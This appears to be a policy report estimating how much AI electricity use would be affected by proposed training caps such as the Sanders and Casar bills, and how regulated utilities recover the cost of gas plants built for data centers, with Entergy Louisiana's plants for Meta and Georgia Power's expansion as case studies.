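# Utilities, energy developers and host regions with a stake in the AI buildout

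## The interests, how they earn from AI demand, and what a training cap would limit

The growth of AI has given some older businesses and public bodies a financial interest in how much computing AI companies do. Electric utilities are planning power stations and transmission lines for data centers, the large buildings full of computers where developers train and run AI models. States have given up tax revenue to attract data centers, and construction unions supply the workers who build them. Some lawmakers, researchers and AI executives want governments to slow the development of the most capable models, and some of them want an international agreement to do it. Such an agreement would be aimed at AI developers, but part of its cost could fall on the people who supply them with power, land and labor. How much would depend on exactly what the agreement limited.

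### Megawatts, gigawatts and the size of the buildout

Engineers describe a data center by the power it can draw at any moment. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The first phase of a new Meta data center, due by early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, compares this to the peak demand of Seattle. At the guide's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours a day for an average American household, 1.7 GW running around the clock would match the use of about 1.4 million homes. Over a year it would come to roughly 15 terawatt-hours (TWh), the unit statisticians use for national consumption.

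Data centers used about 485 TWh worldwide in 2025. The International Energy Agency projects about 950 TWh by 2030, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Boom Can Raise Billions*, which draws on the agency's 2026 figures. Average power draw would rise from about 55 GW to about 108 GW. AI accounts for only part of this. Ostrovsky puts AI computing at "tens of gigawatts" worldwide in mid-2026, and at a few percent of American electricity consumption, less than lighting.

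He also extrapolates the recent trend to 100 GW for American AI data centers alone by the end of the decade, close to the agency's projection for all data centers worldwide. Some of the gap comes from measurement, since a data center's peak demand is higher than its average consumption. The rest comes from disagreement about the future. Power companies have to order equipment years before they learn which forecast was right.

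The money behind the forecasts comes from a handful of buyers. According to Eurasia Review, the agency estimates that five large technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, and it thinks the 2026 figure could be about three-quarters higher, at least $700 billion. Electricity is a small cost next to the chips, and Ostrovsky infers that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably find the money for the power. This makes them unusually good customers, but the relationship is lopsided because a contract that is a minor expense for the technology company may be the largest its supplier has ever signed.

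### How AI demand pays each interest

A regulated utility is a monopoly electricity company. A public body, the utility commission, sets its prices and the return it can earn on its rate base, which is the depreciated value of the plants, lines and substations it has built. A new data center therefore benefits the utility's shareholders mainly by giving the company a reason to build more.

Independent power producers also own power plants, but they have no captive customers and earn only what the market or a contract pays. They earn from AI demand through higher wholesale prices, capacity markets (auctions that pay plants for being available in a future year) and power purchase agreements (long-term contracts to buy a plant's output on agreed terms). The most sought-after buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that build and run the largest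 data center fleets.

Data centers may already be raising power prices considerably. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to the data center buildout, as Ostrovsky reports. That is as much as 19 percentage points, which a producer selling at market prices earns on every unit, whoever the buyer is. Some industry observers instead blame flawed demand forecasts by the regional grid operator. If they are right, producers are already earning money from expected demand by data centers that have not been built, and a credible announcement of a cap could cut that income before any data center used less power.

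Turbine makers earn money when they sell a turbine and later when they maintain it, while gas suppliers earn money only while it runs. Data center developers now buy directly from both, because grid connections are slow and developers can put turbines on their own sites. Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days this way.

A developer restarting a closed nuclear plant or designing a new one spends money for years before it sells any electricity. A hyperscaler's promise to buy the output matters most in those years, because lenders more readily finance a reactor that has a committed buyer.

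State governments collect income tax from the people who build and staff data centers, and sales tax on some of what the operators buy, though many states have waived the sales tax on servers to win the projects. Counties rely on property tax from the land and buildings, and often from the equipment. This revenue can be large for a rural county, and it continues as long as the site operates.

Building trades unions represent electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and other construction workers. A large site gives their members years of work and brings contributions to the unions' pension and health funds. This income ends when construction does, so the unions need another project to follow.

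Unions and turbine makers depend on new construction, as do regulated utilities for their growth, whereas gas suppliers and counties that already host data centers depend on continued operation. An agreement that stopped expansion but left existing data centers running would affect the unions years before it affected those counties.

### What a cap could limit

Proposals to restrain AI differ in whether a government would limit the size of a single training run, a developer's total computing for research and training, or the chips and data centers themselves.

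**A single training run.** Engineers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Recent frontier training, which produces the most capable models, takes around 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Ostrovsky. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar as H.R. 10538 a day later, would set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of that. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would prohibit training, modifying or fine-tuning any system at or above the threshold, or deploying an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established safety rules. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. The bill would also permanently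 ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

On these terms the pause would be stricter than a simple cap on new training, since developers could not even fine-tune their existing large models. They could apparently keep running models they had already released. Running models, known as inference, also uses electricity, so power suppliers' losses would depend largely on how AI's electricity use is split between training and inference.

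The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, again by counting operations. The coalition would also prohibit research that the drafters consider dangerous, and it would track AI chips to check members' compliance.

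Chip tracking answers the practical objection that a developer could evade run limits by splitting one large run into smaller ones or spreading it over several sites. Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece fiercely hostile to the bills, emphasizes this objection and cites real examples, such as Microsoft linking data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can train one model together. But those sites operate openly, so they are not evidence that a developer could hide a run from inspectors who knew where the chips were. Power companies would still sell electricity to a developer that evaded the limit.

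The same article objects that a count of operations measures neither a model's abilities nor its dangers, and notes that lawmakers have set different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, while California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Those thresholds trigger duties for the developer but do not forbid training. They show that governments can write a count of operations into law, but not that they can enforce a cap on training.

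A cap could apply to **a developer's total research and training computing**. It would reach much more electricity than a cap on the largest run, because the final run that produces a model comes after many experiments and abandoned attempts. In figures that Ostrovsky gives for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing spending. Developers also could not get around a cap on the total by splitting a run into pieces. Neither of the bills Sanders has introduced would set such a limit. The nearest proposal is a waiting period that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested in November 2026. It would restrict one use of computing, having a new model help build its successor, but would not limit the total.

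**Chips and data centers.** The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States. A site would count as an AI data center if its operator used it to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also count, whatever its computers were used for, if its capacity exceeded 20 MW and it had either liquid cooling or racks drawing at least 20 kW each. Meta's 1.7 GW phase is 85 times the 20 MW threshold. Because the bill covers both training and inference, it would affect the energy interests far more directly than a limit on training runs.

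The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Among other things, those laws would have to bar new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills or receiving any government subsidy, let affected communities approve or reject each site, and require that the jobs be union jobs at prevailing wages. Building trades unions would thus lose work during the moratorium and gain better terms afterward, while states would lose the tax exemptions they now use to compete for data centers.

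The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws. Without that ban, a US-only moratorium would push some construction abroad, where turbine makers could still supply it but American counties would no longer host it. An international cap would leave fewer places to build.

### Where the proposals stand

No international cap on AI training exists, and no government has announced that it is negotiating one. The most prominent call for coordination from inside the industry has come from Amodei, and he is not asking for a cap on computing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, proposed three steps:

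- AI companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic's CEO said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." The global limits he had in mind were on military uses of biology and on AI systems' ability to improve themselves, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026). He also raised the idea of a worldwide pause on frontier development but called such an agreement "unlikely," according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

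Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moved further from a cap. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined principles for legislation instead. One is the waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help to build the next one. Another would let regulators block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers these thresholds to limits on computing power but proposes no specific values for them. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A delay of that length hardly matters to the owner of a power plant that will run for decades. A capability threshold might matter a good deal, but nobody can estimate its effect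 until someone sets the values.

The American government opposes even slowing AI development. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejected the idea within days of Amodei's first essay, arguing that the country must stay ahead of China. Ten days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote, but it does not limit anyone's computing.

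Both bills remain proposals in Congress. By early November the training pause had 12 co-sponsors in the House and the moratorium had 20, all Democrats, according to Live Trading News, and the training pause had received no hearing or vote. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the prospects of both ideas. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, this one in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Only the training pause is explicitly linked to an international cap. It would make it American policy to pursue international agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill.

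### Stake, organization and power

An interest can stand to lose a great deal from a training cap and still be unable to prevent it. It has a stake if it would lose money or work under the cap. It can organize if it has the staff, funds and members who will act together to turn that loss into coordinated pressure. It has political power if it can change the decision.

The size of a group's stake does not always match its political influence. A small reactor developer may depend entirely on one hyperscaler contract and have almost no staff in Washington. Building trades unions have dues, officers and members who vote, so they can organize quickly even when their stake is modest. Counties are numerous and scattered, which makes joint action hard, yet a single county can delay an enormous project. On election night in November, Effingham County in Georgia postponed its decision on the site plan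 for a 3.2 GW OpenAI campus, according to Live Trading News.

Political influence also depends on who makes the decision. Effingham County controls local land use but has no vote on an international agreement, and a utility's influence with its state commission would count for little in that decision. If a president submitted a training cap as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, so 34 could defeat it even if all 100 voted. Because every state has two senators regardless of how many data centers it hosts, an industry spread over many states might find those 34 votes more easily than a richer industry concentrated in a few. A president could avoid that vote by using an executive agreement instead.

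Contracts, rate cases and tax receipts can show how much an interest would lose, and share prices reflect how much investors believe it would lose. Lobbying disclosures are evidence that an interest is organized. Political power is harder to observe. The best evidence comes from cases where an energy supplier or host region risked losing a large customer and officials had to decide whether to protect it.

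## How much AI electricity goes to frontier training

No AI company publishes how much of its electricity goes to training and how much to inference. Researchers have made estimates from company accounts, chip sales and a few disclosures of power capacity, but most of these estimates measure money or computing capacity rather than electricity.

### Four uses of the same chips

Before a final training run, researchers test designs at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Employees then use the finished models in their own work, such as writing code. This internal use is technically inference, but Anthropic counts it as research in its accounts. The rest of the computing serves paying and non-paying customers.

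An outsider can't separate these uses by reading an electricity meter, because the same chips can do all four. Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Final runs are the easiest to estimate, because outsiders have clues about the number of operations behind a released model but not behind a failed experiment.

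Training has become harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model attempts tasks many times and developers adjust it according to the results. Much of the computing therefore goes into producing answers, as it does when customers use the model. An inspector who could see only a chip's activity might struggle to tell whether it was being used for training or inference.

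Cloud companies also run some customer inference on their own machines. Microsoft's computing for OpenAI's models may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and OpenAI did not pay for it. Anthropic does pay for the equivalent computing, so this kind of inference counts toward Anthropic's total but not OpenAI's.

### Estimates from outside the companies

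The simplest estimate is that AI's power demand divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. It comes from Epoch AI's summary of *Scaling Intelligence*, a forecast Epoch AI wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies. The summary gives no calculation for the split and dates from when Epoch AI put total American AI capacity at about 5 GW. The estimate is a reasonable starting point, but it is not a measurement.

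For final runs alone there is better evidence. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' spending on all research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The research totals for MiniMax and Z.ai came from their stock market filings, and OpenAI's came from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. To price the final runs of the two Chinese companies, they started from the number of operations and worked out how many hours of chip time it would take:

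cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, then drew 50,000 random combinations to see how much their estimates varied. They estimated that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because about 40 percent of the company's final-run spending went on a single model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent.

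The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the electricity one run uses. At 25 percent utilization, 10^26 operations would take about 112 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, according to Epoch AI's documentation, so the run would use roughly 160 gigawatt-hours before cooling. Meta's planned 1.7 GW phase could supply that in four days. A run at the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill would use a tenth as much, and less still on newer chips. For a power company, the number of chips a developer keeps running all year matters much more than any single run.

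These results do not fit the equal split well. If training and experiments used the same amount of power, training would be half of research computing, far above the 10 to 23 percent that Denain and Wu found. Part of the gap could arise because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than electricity. They note that chips in experiments spend more time waiting, when they draw less power, so final runs probably take a larger share of the electricity than of the spending. That would hardly explain the whole gap, though, and of the two estimates, only theirs has a published method.

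A training cap would also apply only to developers that train very large models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest likely went to smaller developers, openly available models that anyone can run, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose ads and posts on social media.

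The world total in that estimate comes from chip sales. By Epoch AI's count, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, has a separate figure for each developer, again for the end of 2025:

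| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of 16 million, but some are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity, which Epoch AI converted to chips using Nvidia's sales. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gave nearly the same answer. Anthropic's number is based mainly on a 1.4 GW estimate in a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI says it had to guess how much of each company's computing goes to its AI laboratory.

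OpenAI is also the only one of the five for which Epoch AI reports a split between research and inference. The split was about even in 2025, with roughly $8 billion going to research computing. In 2024, research took the larger share.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26 before a planned stock market listing. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, and a cost of revenue, essentially what it spends on serving paying customers, of $2.38 billion. The second figure is 27 percent of the first, which Tom's Hardware treats as the upper limit on paying customers' share of the computing and infrastructure costs.

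Shane Downing, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, worked out the rest of the split. He estimated that free use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cost at most $640 million. Subtracting both amounts leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and internal use. This remainder doesn't show how large the final runs were, and it includes employees' everyday use of Claude, which a limit on training might not affect.

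By the same method, the remainder was about 52 percent of computing costs a year earlier. Anthropic's computing spending therefore shifted toward research while its revenue grew fourteenfold, whereas OpenAI's had shifted the other way the year before. These opposite shifts give little basis for predicting the industry's split in 2030.

Cost is also a poor guide to electricity use. Anthropic's computing bill rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that about half of that, $5.0 billion, went to short-term contracts. Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term computing than for comparable computing under long contracts, so the short-term half of the bill bought less than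 half the chip time. If that short-term capacity mostly served customers, their share of the cost would overstate their share of the electricity.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, yet according to the OpenAI memo, it ended the year with about three-quarters as much power capacity. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

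### The load a cap would reach

With these estimates it is possible to work out roughly how much AI computing a cap would affect. For a cap on large runs, the calculation multiplies three fractions:

affected share = capped developers' share of AI computing × research share of their computing × share of that research in runs above the threshold

Suppose the five developers use 38 percent of the world's AI computing, half of that goes to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, and large training runs take 15 percent of the research computing, the average of Denain and Wu's three results. Large runs would then use 0.38 × 0.50 × 0.15, or about 3 percent, of the world's AI computing. A cap on all the developers' research and training would cover 0.38 × 0.50, or 19 percent.

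| Change to the starting values | Cap on large runs | Cap on all research and training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 19% |
| Developers use 31% of AI computing | 2% | 15% |
| Developers use 51% of AI computing | 4% | 26% |
| Research takes 66% of their computing | 4% | 25% |
| Large runs take 10% of research | 2% | 19% |
| Large runs take 23% of research | 4% | 19% |
| Large runs take 50% of research | 10% | 19% |
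| 51%, 66% and 23% together | 8% | 34% |

The 31 and 51 percent figures come from dividing the same 6.1 million by Epoch AI's higher and lower world totals. The 51 percent figure is probably too high, because slower installation would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. The 66 percent figure is Downing's estimate for Anthropic and includes internal use.

The least certain input is the share of research computing that goes to large runs. Denain and Wu counted released models, some of them too small to reach a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. But a legal limit would also cover large models that companies trained and never released and, under the Sanders and Casar bill, fine-tuning. If Epoch AI's equal split is right, with a third of the developers' computing in training, the affected share would be 13 percent. Otherwise, the share affected by a cap on large runs stays below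 a tenth unless several inputs are wrong in the same direction.

If AI computing draws 20 GW worldwide, the starting values imply that the cap on runs would apply to about 0.6 GW and the cap on research to 3.8 GW, or 6.8 GW using the highest research figure in the table. A cap would not necessarily remove that load. If governments limited research computing to its current level, the existing load could continue and only growth would stop.

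All these shares are for the end of 2025, and the developers' part is likely to grow. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing and expand a third faster than everyone else, which brings them to about 80 percent within five years. If half of their computing went to research, a cap on research would cover 40 percent of the world's AI computing from those two companies alone. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, but the direction is plausible. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027.

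Training is also more concentrated than a worldwide average would suggest. Epoch AI and the power institute forecast that the largest single training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. A utility serving a campus built for such runs could have most of its AI load exposed to a cap, while another utility with the same total load could have almost none exposed. The first utility's loss would depend on whether the campus's developer had another use for the site.

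### Whether the chips would move to customers

An AI developer that has to stop a training run still has the chips. If customers want more computing than it can supply, it can use those chips to serve them, and its electricity use will hardly change.

There is good evidence of unmet demand for computing. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute." A company about to sell shares has a reason to say this, but Muppidi and Huang report that a computing shortage also led Anthropic to limit free use and raise some prices. Across the industry, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

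Moving chips between uses also looks practical. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) describes how Anthropic assigns its pool of chips to whatever use is most productive. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center where xAI had trained Grok 4, and part of a second site. The owner of Colossus 1 no longer needed it for its own models. Anthropic could also be using Colossus 1 for training, so the deal shows only that a training site can find a new tenant quickly.

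If OpenAI used all its research computing to serve customers, its inference capacity would double. Anthropic's would almost triple, based on the first-half costs. Customers might not buy that much at current prices. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

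An owner who has already paid for chips has reason to keep running them even if the price of computing falls, as long as customers pay more than the cost of power and upkeep. Because electricity is so cheap next to the hardware, falling prices would hurt developers and chip owners long before they reduced electricity use. The argument that a training cap would barely affect electricity use is therefore fairly strong for data centers already in operation, especially if the cap covered only large runs and freed a few percent of the world's AI computing. It is weaker for a cap on all research, and it applies little to data centers that have not been built yet.

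### Whether slower progress would reduce later demand

Developers order new data centers because they expect demand for AI to grow, partly as a result of better models. Ostrovsky argues that larger models attract more demand because they are more capable, and that this has outweighed the savings from more efficient hardware and software. A training cap would weaken this source of demand but leave the efficiency savings in place. By Epoch AI's figures, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40 percent a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26 percent. Over four years at those rates, customers would have to use between 2.5 and 3.8 times as much computing to keep power demand level.

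Demand for AI might well keep growing even if the computing used for frontier training were capped. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 50 million in 2023 to roughly 1 billion in June 2026, and businesses are still finding uses for existing models. Epoch AI notes that demand may also be surging for openly available models such as DeepSeek's, although these are somewhat behind the best. Researchers could also keep improving models within a fixed amount of computing. Nobody has separated the demand that comes from better models from the demand that comes from people adopting existing ones, and the growth figures can't be used to do so because both happened over the same years.

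Even a modest slowdown in growth could matter more than the training share. Data center power requirements have been roughly doubling every year, and three more years at that rate would multiply them by eight. If a cap slowed growth to 86 percent a year, demand would end up 19 percent below the forecast, the same proportion that the research cap affects in the starting case. If growth slowed to 50 percent a year, demand would be 58 percent below the forecast. A utility that had ordered equipment for the eightfold increase would then have plants it could not fully use, even if every existing data center still bought as much power as before.

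## How regulated utilities recover the cost of plants built for AI

A regulated utility may not lose money on half-used plants. If one large customer stops buying power, the commission that sets the utility's prices can raise them for everyone else.

### The revenue formula

A utility asks for new prices in a rate case, a legal proceeding in which the commission decides how much the company may collect each year. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, describe the calculation:

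revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)

The company recovers its operating costs, depreciation and taxes but makes no profit on them. Its profit comes from the allowed return on its investment. That return is an average of the interest rate the company pays its lenders and the return on equity, the percentage the commission lets shareholders earn. Customers usually pay for fuel through a separate charge on their bills.

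Suppose a utility builds a gas plant for $1 billion and depreciates it in equal amounts over 30 years. It borrows half the money at 5 percent and raises the other half from shareholders, for whom the commission allows a 10 percent return, so the overall allowed return is 7.5 percent. The plant costs $30 million a year to run, including property tax but not fuel, and the income tax rate is 25 percent.

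| $ million | Year 1 | Year 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate base at start of year | 1,000 | 500 |
| Operating costs and property tax | 30 | 30 |
| Depreciation | 33 | 33 |
| Income tax | 17 | 8 |
| Return to lenders | 25 | 13 |
| Return to shareholders | 50 | 25 |
| **Revenue requirement** | **155** | **109** |

Over 30 years, customers would pay about $3.3 billion, not counting fuel. Shareholders would get back their $500 million and earn another $775 million, three-quarters of it in the first 15 years.

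The commission sets prices that should produce this revenue if sales match the forecast, but nobody guarantees it. If a large customer leaves between rate cases, the utility bears the loss until the commission sets new prices.

### Why the formula rewards building

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described the incentive in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). If the allowed return exceeds the return investors require, every extra dollar of plant adds to profit, so the company will choose a method of supplying power that uses more capital than the cheapest method.

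If investors in the example would have accepted 8 percent instead of 10, the surplus in the first year is:

$1 billion × 50% × (10% − 8%) = $10 million

The utility would earn no such surplus on electricity it bought from another company at cost, even if buying it were cheaper for customers. If the allowed return only matched what investors require, the incentive would disappear.

Researchers have tested the idea on American power companies since the 1970s, with mixed results. Separate 1974 studies by Léon Courville and Robert Spann found signs that utilities used too much capital, as did H. Craig Petersen a year later. William Boyes found no such effect in 1976. More recently, *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, by Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis, used rate cases going back to the 1980s and estimated a moderate effect, with an extra percentage point of allowed return on equity raising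 new investment by about 5 percent.

Utilities also face pressures in the other direction. Between rate cases, a utility keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs, and a commission can refuse to approve a plant or exclude the cost of a bad one. Utilities say they need the returns they get because investors could otherwise send their money to a utility in another state. Consumer advocates call this fearmongering, according to *Some states blast utilities for ‘blatant corporate greed’ as profits rise* (Levy, 2026). One of them, the former utility executive Mark Ellis, estimates that excess profit makes up about 10 percent of a typical customer's bill.

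The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for lower rates, found that the profits of 110 utilities rose from just under $39 billion in 2021 to over $52 billion in 2024, Levy reports. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because investment that customers need raises profits too.

Charles Hua, who runs the nonprofit PowerLines, thinks AI matters to utilities mainly because it gives them a reason to build that regulators will accept. Electricity demand was roughly flat for almost two decades, which made large building programs hard to defend. Hua told Blum (2026), in *The new politics of electricity*, that data centers are now the "perfect justification" for them.

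### When the contract is shorter than the plant's life

A contract with a data center usually ends long before the utility has finished depreciating the plant behind it. If the customer's payments follow ordinary depreciation, then:

unrecovered share = 1 − (contract years ÷ depreciation years)

With a 15-year contract and 30-year depreciation, half the plant's cost is still outstanding when the contract ends. For the $1 billion plant, that is $500 million, and the utility would need $109 million from some source in year 16. With 40-year depreciation, 62.5 percent would be outstanding.

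The outstanding half of the plant's cost becomes stranded only if nobody needs the plant. The data center might renew its contract, or the utility might use the plant to replace an older one. A contract could also leave nothing outstanding by making the customer pay $67 million a year in depreciation instead of $33 million. Minimum bills protect other customers during the contract, but not afterward unless they include these faster payments.

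### Entergy Louisiana's plants for Meta

In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission let Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, build three gas plants for a Meta data center in Richland Parish. The plants total 2,262 MW, according to the commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. Meta's contract runs for 15 years.

The terms are in a settlement attached to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). Entergy did not have to seek competing bids and could limit the choice to plants it would own. Averch and Johnson's argument applies most directly in this situation. Entergy can begin recovering each plant's cost in the first billing month after the plant starts running. If it cannot adjust its prices then, it may record the cost as an asset and add a return until it can. The settlement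 also treats the plants as "system resources for all ELL customers," so if Meta left, other customers could use the plants but might also have to pay for them.

The commission's staff consultants said that Meta's minimum bill would cover "100% of the cost of these three new generators," S&P Global reported. If Meta ended the contract early, its termination fee would not cover the full cost of the project, although Entergy and the staff had asked for full coverage. Critics, including representatives of large industrial companies, also objected that the contract is with a Meta subsidiary, Laidley LLC, rather than Meta itself.

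Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association signed the settlement. The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that had asked the commission to dismiss the application, did not sign. The commission approved it four to one, with Davante Lewis objecting, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). Foster Campbell, who proposed the approval, emphasized jobs in one of the state's poorest regions.

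Costs have risen since then. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Waterford 5, one of the three plants, will cost $1.755 billion, 63 percent more than the original estimate, and that the whole project will cost $4.36 billion. If Entergy depreciated the whole project over 30 years and Meta's payments matched the depreciation, about $2.2 billion would still be unrecovered when the contract ended.

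According to SAN's *In race for AI data centers*, Entergy now wants to build seven more plants for a second Meta data center next to the first, under a 20-year contract with another Meta subsidiary, Evest LLC. Each plant would be 754 MW, for a total of about 5.3 GW. Entergy says Meta will pay the full cost of its service and save other customers $2.7 billion, but it did not answer SAN's questions about how it calculated the savings.

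Estimates of the cost vary. WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs* (2026) gives more than $16 billion for the plants and more than $21 billion in total, while Biz New Orleans' *Entergy Reports 35% Increase in Quarterly Earnings* describes a $12.9 billion proposal. If the plants cost $16 billion and are depreciated over 30 years, a third of the cost, or $5.3 billion, would remain unrecovered when a 20-year contract ended. According to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*, Lewis raised the same concern in March, asking what customers would pay if Meta did not renew after 20 years.

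In April the commission voted four to one to decide on the seven plants within eight months, without competitive bidding or the usual recommendation from an administrative judge. Entergy has since settled with the commission's staff, and a final vote is due on December 16. Opponents have asked a court to stop the vote, claiming that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). A December analysis by the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis found that the expansion could expose other customers to higher bills and infrastructure costs (White, 2026, *Report warns Meta’s power build-out could drive up Entergy customers’ bills*). Cathy Kunkel, who wrote the analysis, had testified for opponents of the first three plants.

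### Georgia Power's ten gigawatts

Georgia's commission made a larger commitment in December 2025, a month after voters removed the incumbent commissioners on the ballot. It unanimously certified about 9,885 MW of new capacity for Georgia Power, roughly two-thirds of it gas and the rest batteries, some paired with renewable power. According to *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion* (Herrera, 2026), construction will cost an estimated $16.5 billion, but customers could pay $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades. That is three to four times the construction cost, a ratio similar to the one in the example, where customers would pay $3.3 billion for a $1 billion plant.

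Georgia Power held a competition for the new capacity. The winners included its own plants and power purchase agreements with other companies, one of them an affiliate. The certification followed months of contested hearings and an agreement with the commission's staff.

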